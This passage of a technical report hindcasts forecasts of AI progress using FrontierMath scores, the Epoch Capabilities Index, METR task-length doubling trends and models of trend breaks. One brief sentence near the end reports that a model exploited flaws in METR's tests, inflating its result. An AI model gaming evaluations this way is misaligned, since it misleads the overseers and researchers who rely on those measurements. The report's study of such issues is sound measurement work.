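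The hindcast below (own calculation) tests whether a fitted curve would have helped. Each forecast uses only the scores up to the month in the first column, with time counted in whole months. The first figure in each cell comes from extending a least-squares line through the log-odds, assuming a ceiling of 100%, and the second comes from extending a line through the percentages.

| Forecast made | "No change" | January (31%) | March (38%) | June (88%) | September (98%) |
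|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 13% | 28% / 20% | 43% / 25% | 67% / 33% | 85% / 40% |
| November 2025 | 19% | 31% / 24% | 48% / 30% | 73% / 40% | 89% / 50% |
| January 2026 | 31% | – | 48% / 37% | 73% / 50% | 89% / 63% |
| March 2026 | 38% | – | – | 65% / 50% | 83% / 63% |

In July 2025 there was only one score, too few to fit a line. From October onwards, the log-odds line was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 12 of 13 cases. It was less accurate only between January and March 2026, when the record rose by 6 points and the line predicted 17.

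The log-odds line also beat the straight line in 11 of the 13 cases, usually by a wider margin at longer lead times. If saturation means a score of 90%, the log-odds lines predict it between September and November 2026, and the straight lines predict it between March 2027 and May 2028. The record passed 90% between mid-June and September 2026.

The log-odds forecasts for June were still 14 to 23 points too low, and the faulty problems may explain much of that. If no model could get credit for any of the 19 problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, the highest possible score on version 1 was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 60% of the solvable problems. Dividing the first five scores by 0.62 and refitting the line gives forecasts of 84% for June and 94% for September (own calculation), much closer to the actual scores. Nobody could have made this correction in March, because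 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* did not report until May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

### Early scores don't reveal the ceiling

All of these log-odds forecasts assumed a ceiling. Estimating it from the data would have made them far less accurate. The table compares three S-curves with different ceilings, each fitted to the five scores up to March 2026 (own calculation).

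| Month | Record | Ceiling of 45% | Ceiling of 62% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| October 2025 | 13% | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| November 2025 | 19% | 19% | 18% | 17% |
| January 2026 | 31% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| March 2026 | 38% | 38% | 40% | 42% |
| June 2026 | 88% | 43% | 52% | 65% |
| September 2026 | 98% | 45% | 58% | 83% |

The curve that levels off at 45% fits the first five scores best, but the curve that rises to 100% misses them by at most 5 points. That is well within the noise, since the standard error on a score of 38% is about 7 points. By September the two forecasts differ by 38 points, and if the better-fitting curve is right, the benchmark never saturates.

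While the score is far below the ceiling *c*, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential *c e*^(*k*(*t* − *t*₅₀)). A higher ceiling with a later midpoint *t*₅₀ can give the same exponential as a lower ceiling with an earlier one, so early data can determine the growth rate *k* but not the ceiling and midpoint separately.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, fitting a model of infection and lockdown to Spanish COVID-19 data. Even when new infections were already slowing, the model couldn't determine when they would peak or whether the lockdown would be enough to stop the spread. Forecasts were reliable for a short time, after which the range of predicted outcomes widened very quickly. The same thing happened with error-free simulated data, so better data would not remove the uncertainty.

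Benchmark forecasters have one advantage over epidemiologists: the test's designers usually know roughly where the ceiling is. But the designers can't tell them where the midpoint of a new test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, on which nearly all models still score close to zero.

### Saturation is not the same as ability

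A forecast of when a benchmark will saturate applies only to one test run in one way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a test of unfamiliar game-like environments, the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether the benchmark was saturated in September 2026 therefore depends on the setup.

In mathematics, benchmark saturation and real-world ability arrived at about the same time. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but solved none of the problems in Epoch AI's separate collection of open research questions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. By the time GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4 six months later, it had already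 helped solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August.

In other fields the gap could be much longer. Lee points out that benchmarks use self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, while much paid work depends on other people and on changing goals. Polling in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. An S-curve fitted to test scores cannot be used to estimate how long that gap will last.

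### Joining tests into one index

Tier 4 was useful for measuring progress for little more than a year. For a longer trend, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many tests, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method assumes that model *m* scores on benchmark *b*

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is the same S-curve as before, *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

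Suppose that α is 1 for both an old test and a new one. If a model scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one, its capability is one unit above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's, so the new test is two units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new test is therefore two units above the old one. It would score about 88% on the old test (own calculation), and we can estimate this without running the test. The paper applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores. The fit didn't use release dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose roughly linearly over time.

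The equation does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. The public index sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

A single score per model is useful only because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests this may be because a general ability underlies them all, or because AI companies work on every tested subject before each release. If the second explanation is right, the index is a poor guide to subjects that nobody tests. It also averages over differences between subjects. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that 6-point gap equals about five months of progress (own calculation).

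### A three-year extrapolation after one year

The paper found that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend for three years from October 2025 adds 1.65 units, about three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper warns that a slowdown in compute could flatten the trend and that AI's contribution to research could steepen it.

This forecast has to be converted to points on the public index before it can be compared with later scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit is about 24 points and the forecast is about 13 points a year. The table starts from GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 in October 2025 and uses scores that Epoch AI published later. Globaia, which charts the same index, gives the same November record. The ranges allow only for uncertainty in the slope,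 and the skill score compares the forecast's absolute errors with those of a "no change" forecast (own calculation).

| Date | Record | Forecast | Too low by | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 159 (157–161) | 3 points | 0.72 |
| Mid-September 2026 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 163 (160–165) | 3 points | 0.79 |
| 9 November 2026 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 165 (162–168) | 9 points | 0.60 |

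The first two misses are about as large as the uncertainty in a single model's score. For example, Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159 to 166. The third miss is too large to be explained by that uncertainty. The extrapolated line reaches 174 around July 2027, almost nine months after the record did. Even with the slope of about 15 points a year that Epoch AI measured after the 2024 acceleration, the November forecast would have been 7 points too low.

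Part of the November miss may come from a change in the index. By then Epoch AI had raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169 within two months, so either the scale or the testing had shifted slightly. That still leaves a gap of several points. In an earlier hindcast in the paper, a line fitted to scores up to September 2024 also slightly underestimated the following year's scores, although the paper uses that date as a deliberately hard case, just before reasoning models took the lead.

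How long the line can continue depends partly on compute. The paper estimates that better methods alone, with training compute held fixed, would add about 0.3 units a year, and that each multiplication of compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units. If compute grows fivefold each year, the total is 0.57 units a year, close to the observed 0.55. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the total would drop to 0.45 units, or about 11 points (own calculation). These figures are rough because estimates for better methods alone range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

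### Are the units equal?

All of this treats a point on the index as a fixed amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit of fixed size. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but a rise from 130 to 140 on the index may not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. If it isn't, a straight line on the chart doesn't mean steady progress.

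Lewis's argument starts with σ in the equation above. This S-curve determines how far apart two scores are, but the data don't require that shape. The paper also tested a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the fit was practically the same. Lewis considers this a minor problem because changing the curve mostly affects small gaps between models. Even replacing the index with a plain ranking of models changes little, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97.

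A more serious problem is that people design new benchmarks to separate the latest models. If progress slowed while each new benchmark spread its scores over a narrower range of ability, the index could still rise in a straight line. The fitting procedure can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark has an S-curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data give the order of the models but not the distances between them. Even a perfect scale of ability to answer benchmark questions would not measure ability in mathematics or programming. Lewis compares using it that way to judging a footballer by sprint times.

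The best reply is to measure forecast errors in time instead of points. Stretching part of the scale would change the 9-point miss and all three skill scores in the table, but not the day a model first passed Claude Fable 5 or the fact that a model reached 174 almost nine months before the extrapolated date. Forecasters can also avoid relying on what a unit means by converting a predicted index value into predicted results on particular tests and checking those. This is possible because the index explains, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

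This justifies using the index for forecasting, but not the claim that AI improved twice as much this year as last. The choice of scale still affects the forecast, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Hindcasts can help choose between scales. Lewis also objects that extending a measure "in its own terms" conveniently postpones the question of what a high value would mean. He prefers to argue from concrete quantities such as revenue, employment or security incidents. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking specific milestones. Both are closer to what people care about, but they usually arrive later than test scores.

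### The cost of the next test

The index can remain useful after individual benchmarks saturate only if people keep building harder ones. The usual design was a text-only test with short tasks and easily graded answers, on which human experts beat the models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls that design obsolete and suggests giving up at least one of its features, for example by using images, much longer tasks or work that needs human judges. Each of these changes takes more time and money.

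Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Checking the answers is expensive too. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, and the later audit still found errors in 42% of the problems. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that FrontierMath's makers expected saturation within a year or two. Only months later, when the corrected version of the easier tiers came out, Claude Fable 5 already scored 87% on it.

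Unsolved problems avoid some of this expense, since nobody has to write the answers in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 such problems, all open as of August 2026, that the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected for their significance and difficulty. But nobody knows how many unsolved problems a model could solve within the test's budget, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to the early scores will have to guess the ceiling as well as the date.

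## Task length: testing the doubling trend against later models

Task length has no maximum, so a forecaster who extends METR's trend doesn't have to guess where the curve will flatten. But METR's tests have a longest task, and by early 2026 the best models could already solve most of the long tasks at least some of the time.

### From timed people to a trend line

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR measured task length because AI agents seemed to have most of the skills they needed for single steps but had trouble stringing many steps together.

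Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours attempting the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so successes at one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

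Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, σ is the S-curve forecasters also use for benchmark scores, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's task-length horizon.

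The same curve gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is usually four to six times shorter than the 50% length. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's 50% length as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% length as 25 minutes. If the ratio is five, a model with a 50% chance of success on five-hour tasks has a 95% chance on tasks of about ten minutes, an 80% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 25-hour tasks (own calculation).

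The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length. METR explains that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is an ordinary regression of the logarithm of *h* on the models' release dates. The models range from GPT-2 in 2019, at two seconds, to o3 in 2025, at about 110 minutes. On the fitted line, *h* doubles every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the tasks and attempts 10,000 times, so it shows how much the slope depends on METR's choice of tasks and on luck. It doesn't account for a later change in the slope.

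### From past doublings to future ones

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line and estimated that AI would manage month-long tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That estimate depends on several assumptions beyond the trend itself.

The task-length trend assumes that human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. This is broadly true, since the logarithm of human time accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in models' average success rates. But when Drew Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's task-length horizon was about four minutes, so some of the measured growth between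 2023 and early 2025 required only a small improvement in ability. The flat stretch can't explain why growth has been so fast since then, because the best models were already past it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

The estimate also assumes that a doubling means much the same thing at long task lengths as at short ones, which Cotra doubts. Teams routinely split a month-long software project into parts, but nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. If very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of almost any size, and the trend would then understate what they can do. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. METR tries to keep bundles out of its data by counting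 a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Steady exponential growth is a further assumption. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The doubling time is less certain. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from the 2024 models alone, and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming tasks with rougher time estimates. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

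Whatever has caused the growth must also continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted early in 2026 that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. Tenfold growth each year is a doubling every 3.6 months (own calculation), the same rate reported in November 2026, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by then. It could still come in 2027. Limits on compute could also slow the trend, and AI's own contribution to research could speed it up.

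The most disputed assumption is that METR's tasks are representative of ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on equally long tidy ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. So the trend might correctly show how fast models are improving at real work, even if it gives the wrong length for the tasks they can complete.

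### A hindcast from March 2025

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, put the best model's time horizon at about 50 minutes. A forecaster at the time could have used either the long-run doubling time of seven months or the faster pace since 2024, which METR had noted might be three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls the faster rate speculative because it rested on only six models.

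The table compares forecasts using a seven-month doubling time with forecasts using a four-month one, the middle of the faster range (own calculation). Each forecast starts from the highest value METR had published by that month. In each cell, the first figure uses the seven-month doubling time and the second uses the four-month one. The second column also serves as the "no change" forecast.

| Forecast made | Latest value | September 2025 (2.3 hours) | December 2025 (4.8 hours) | March 2026 (12 hours) | November 2026 (about 40 hours) |
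|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 50 minutes | 1.5 / 2.4 | 2.0 / 4.0 | 2.7 / 6.7 | 6 / 27 |
| September 2025 | 2.3 hours | – | 3.1 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 6.5 | 9 / 26 |
| December 2025 | 4.8 hours | – | – | 6.5 / 8.1 | 14 / 33 |
| March 2026 | 12 hours | – | – | – | 26 / 48 |

The September value is tdo's figure for GPT-5. The December value, for Claude Opus 4.5, comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The March value is Cotra's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and the last value is the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra.

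Forecasts from the seven-month rate were too low in all ten cases, by 1.4 doublings on average. Those from the four-month rate were too low in eight cases and missed by 0.5 doublings on average. A forecast of "no change" missed by 2.7 on average. The skill score against "no change" is 0.48 for the seven-month rate and 0.83 for the four-month rate. The four-month rate has a skill score of 0.66 against the seven-month rate, which is a much harder baseline (own calculations).

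If a useful forecast is one within a factor of two, the seven-month doubling rate gave useful forecasts for less than nine months. Its forecasts from March 2025 were within that range at six months but not at nine, and those from September 2025 were within it at three months but not at six. The error from the March 2025 start grew from 0.6 doublings at six months to 2.7 at 20 months, roughly as the error formula for exponential trends predicts when the slope is wrong. The four-month rate stayed within a factor of two in every case, including the 20-month forecast.

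With a stricter threshold of half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, the four-month rate failed in five of the ten cases. One of the failed forecasts covered only three months, while the eight-month forecast from March to November 2026 passed. The errors did not clearly grow with forecast length. Over a few months, the size and timing of individual releases matter more than a small error in the slope.

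The ten cases provide less evidence than ten independent ones would, because they come from only five measurements and six of them include the jump from 4.8 to 12 hours between December and March. A four-month doubling time also wasn't the obvious choice in March 2025. Over the full 20 months, a five-month doubling time gives 13 hours and a three-month one gives 85, so a forecaster who had correctly guessed that the trend had sped up would still have faced a sixfold range (own calculation).

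No one could have predicted the size of the miss from the published interval for the long-run slope. Extending 50 minutes for 20 months at doubling times of 240 and 166 days, the ends of that interval, gives about 5 and 11 hours, and the outcome was around 40 (own calculation). One warning sign was available in the paper's later version, where o3 lies well above the long-run line (p = 0.006).

Forecasters who reacted to the newest data points didn't always do better. Extending GPT-5's result at Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time gives about 20 hours for November 2026, half the outcome (own calculation). In early 2026, akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, calculated a doubling time of 49 days from the step between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Extending that rate from March to November gives about 380 hours (own calculation). akimakimov preferred a curve that accelerated more gently and gave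 60 hours for July, but that was also too fast if the November figure of about 40 hours is right.

From March 2025 to November 2026, the record doubled 5.6 times, or once every 3.6 months (own calculation). That agrees with the doubling time reported for METR's update, but the agreement depends on rounded start and end figures. *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive Beth Barnes, puts the early level at about an hour, which would make the doubling time 3.8 months.

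### Forecast error and measurement error

A forecast can look wrong because the trend changed or because METR mismeasured the models. The outcome for March 2026 is especially uncertain, since Claude Opus 4.6's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. The seven-month forecast of 2.7 hours is well below the interval, so measurement noise probably doesn't explain the miss. The four-month forecast of 6.7 hours is inside it. The doubling time over the previous year was 4.5 months if the true value was 5.3 hours, and 1.9 months if it was 66 hours (own calculation). A forecaster therefore can't tell from this result alone whether four months was too slow.

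The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were too long for the model to solve reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The expansion in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but these soon proved too few. By Cotra's count, 19 of the software tasks took people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data put a lower bound on its ability but barely constrain how high it could be.

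When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Until METR introduced longer tasks in November, its results could show that a forecast of eight hours was too low, but not whether a forecast of 20 or 40 hours was more accurate.

The human completion times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 task lengths are expert estimates, because METR had no usable human measurement for those tasks. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original set, 286 succeeded, and METR excludes the failures from the average. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who failed might have needed much more time.

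*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November to see how much such choices matter. The table lists those results alongside other measurement problems. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, using a 3.6-month doubling time.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on a model's task-length horizon | In doublings | In months of progress |
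|---|---|---|---|
| METR's correction of a fitting mistake, March 2026 | Up to 20% lower for recent models | −0.3 | 1 |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | 28–47% higher | +0.4 to +0.6 | 1 to 2 |
| Systematic error in human times, as large as the spread between people | Up to 2.3 times higher or lower | ±1.2 | 4 |
| 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12 | −1.2 to +2.5 | 4 down, 9 up |

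Despite these changes in level, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If people are generally faster or slower than METR thinks, every model's value shifts by a similar factor, and the slope stays the same. Kwa and colleagues also trust the slope more than any single value, because selecting easy tasks raises all the models' values together. An error shared by all of METR's measurements would mostly cancel out of the hindcast, which uses those measurements for both the starting value and the outcome.

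Even so, a 10% error in the doubling time compounds, changing the predicted task length by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 over 20 months at the recent pace (own calculation). Forecasting when AI will reach a given task length also requires an estimate of the current level, and an error of a factor of 2.3 in that level moves the date by about four months in either direction.

Errors that affect the newest models more than earlier ones can change the slope. The fitting mistake involved regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting it had less effect on earlier models. akimakimov's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, apparently from before the correction, was 14.5 hours, about a fifth more than the later estimate. ErnestScribbler raises another possible source of error, which can't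 be tested with the public data. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger professionals, the long tasks would look too short, recent models would look weaker than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated.

Cheating is a newer problem of the same kind. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model exploited flaws in the test.

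### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues mention the growing difficulty of measurement in the title of their November update. METR had added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old set, and the exponential trend continued on them. If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, models would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, a year before the earliest date in the 2025 paper's range (own calculation). This projection applies only to the kinds of tasks METR tests.

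The new and old values are not perfectly comparable. If the new tasks are half a doubling easier or harder for their length, the last column of the hindcast shifts by as much as the four-month rate's average error. Even with that shift, the seven-month rate would have been too low from every starting date.

The update also tested models on work that is harder to score, and they did worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

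Either way, this is an improvement, but nobody can fit a doubling time to a move between two verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to stay difficult to establish. This is a serious gap for forecasters because choosing what to research next is the sort of work that would matter if AI began to automate its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly cautions that the three measures on which it found acceleration are mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

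### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

OpenAI published its own evidence two days before METR's update. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from OpenAI employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) combined OpenAI's figures with similar ones from Google and concluded that the METR trend badly misleads people about what AI can do at work.

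Naam compares task lengths at 80% success. When he matches the models, the length implied by benchmark scores is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, he gets 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google (own calculation).

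Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, and critics objected that the index may not be the right measure. METR's own results suggest a lower number. If the best models have a 50% chance of completing week-long tasks, and the length they can complete 80% of the time is still four to six times shorter, then that length is 7 to 10 hours. This is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times (own calculation).

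Part of the factor of 33 may come from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR uses times for people new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires. When Kwa and colleagues compared times on a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI measures length by how long its own staff would take, familiarity with the code could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7 to explain (own calculation).

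Impossible tasks, another of the objections Naam answers, could matter just as much. METR checks that its tasks have solutions, but an employee may ask for something that can't be done or that depends on missing information. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible whatever their length, and that the 80% length would otherwise be a fifth of the 50% length. To reach 80% overall, the model has to succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks. The 80% length falls to a fifth of what it was, while the 50% length falls by only a third. If a fifth of requests are impossible, no task is short enough for an 80% success rate (own calculation). A comparison at 50% would be much less sensitive to impossible tasks.

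Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam replies to this too, but complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check it properly.

Even if these explanations are right, the gap matters to someone deciding whether to give a model real work, because that work includes vague requests and missing context. The evidence also fits METR's caution that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. METR expects task-length horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than under automatic tests.

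For forecasting, the growth rate matters more than the gap. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33 and the doubling time at 3.6 months, everyday work would lag the METR trend by about 18 months (own calculation), and the trend would still be a useful guide. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would imply. This is the strongest part of the case against using the trend for real work, but it conflicts with the 2025 finding that models improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks.

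But four months is only about one doubling at METR's recent pace. Employees also tend to give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate even if the models were improving quickly. A company could control for this by running each new model on the same sample of real requests, including the messy ones. Until somebody publishes results like these covering a year or more, forecasters can extend METR's trend to predict METR's next results, but they have no tested way to use it to predict when models will be able to do ordinary work.

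## Trend breaks: when the fitted line stops applying

The seven-month doubling rate gave poor forecasts of task length after March 2025 mainly because the trend had already become steeper. A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's slope or form. On a chart, it is easy to confuse with noise, a change in the measurement or a one-off jump.

A single record score can't show why a model landed above the trend line. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model scores 7 points above the line. If the cause is noise, the next models will fall back to the line. If the testers have made the test easier, the gap will vanish once they rescore the older models. If there was a one-off jump, later scores will rise at the old rate, about 7 points above the old line. If the slope has doubled, the gap will keep growing and reach 30 points two years after the break (own calculation).

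A temporary change in a trend's growth rate permanently shifts its level. *METR Time Horizons* considers a case in which task length doubles every 3.5 months for two years and then returns to doubling every seven months. From then on, models would handle tasks about ten times as long as on the old trend.

### What one fitted line leaves out

The error formula for exponential trends accounts for random shocks and for error in the estimated slope, but it assumes that the true slope never changes. Regression bands assume the same. A longer history narrows the error ranges from both but doesn't make a future break less likely.

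The simplest way to include this risk is to assume that breaks arrive at a constant average rate of λ per year, however long the trend has lasted. The chance of no break within *t* years is then

$$P(\text{no break}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The table shows how much this depends on the rate (own calculation).

| Average rate of breaks | No break in 1 year | No break in 3 years | No break in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
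| 0.1 a year (one per decade) | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 0.25 a year (one every four years) | 78% | 47% | 29% |
| 0.5 a year (one every two years) | 61% | 22% | 8% |

A forecast can still be roughly right if the trend breaks late, because the break has little time to change the outcome. When METR's doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6, growth rose by about 1.6 doublings a year. A break of that size takes about seven and a half months to move the outcome one doubling away from the forecast. If such breaks occur at a rate of 0.25 a year, the chance that none has yet moved the outcome that far is 91% after one year, 55% after three and 33% after five (own calculation).

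Breaks also make the error grow faster with lead time. If a break changes the slope by Δ when *u* years of a τ-year forecast have passed, it adds an error of Δ(τ − *u*). If changes in either direction are equally likely and have a typical size *s*, summing over all the times at which a break could occur gives an error variance of

$$\lambda s^2 \int_0^{\tau} (\tau-u)^2\,du = \frac{\lambda s^2 \tau^3}{3}$$

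Shocks add variance in proportion to the lead time τ, and a misjudged slope adds it in proportion to τ². Variance from breaks grows faster than either, so breaks outweigh both at long enough lead times. The next table assumes 0.25 breaks a year with a typical size of 1.6 doublings a year, a six-year history, and yearly shocks with an invented standard deviation of one doubling. All entries are standard deviations in doublings (own calculation).

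| Lead time | Shocks and slope estimate | Breaks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 years | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

In this example, leaving out breaks hardly matters for a one-year forecast, but it makes the five-year error band half as wide as it should be. Even at one year, a few forecasts would miss by a lot because a break occurred, while most would be as accurate as the ordinary band implies.

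### The 2024 acceleration

To choose a rate of trend breaks, a forecaster has to count past ones, and the best documented is the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. In METR's task-length data, Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, and estimates that it began in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out that September, so they can't be the whole explanation if the April date is right, but that date is an estimate from noisy scores. Epoch AI advises caution with index values from before 2023, so the earlier slope is uncertain too.

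In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration using what were in effect hindcasts. Its researchers fitted eight candidate curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data. They scored each curve's predictions of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the error on models released in the six months after the last data point used.

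Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's task-length horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. The best predictor across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so 2024 brought both a one-off jump and a trend break. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did almost as well on individual measures. The data therefore showed that progress had sped up, but not whether it would continue at the new pace or keep accelerating.

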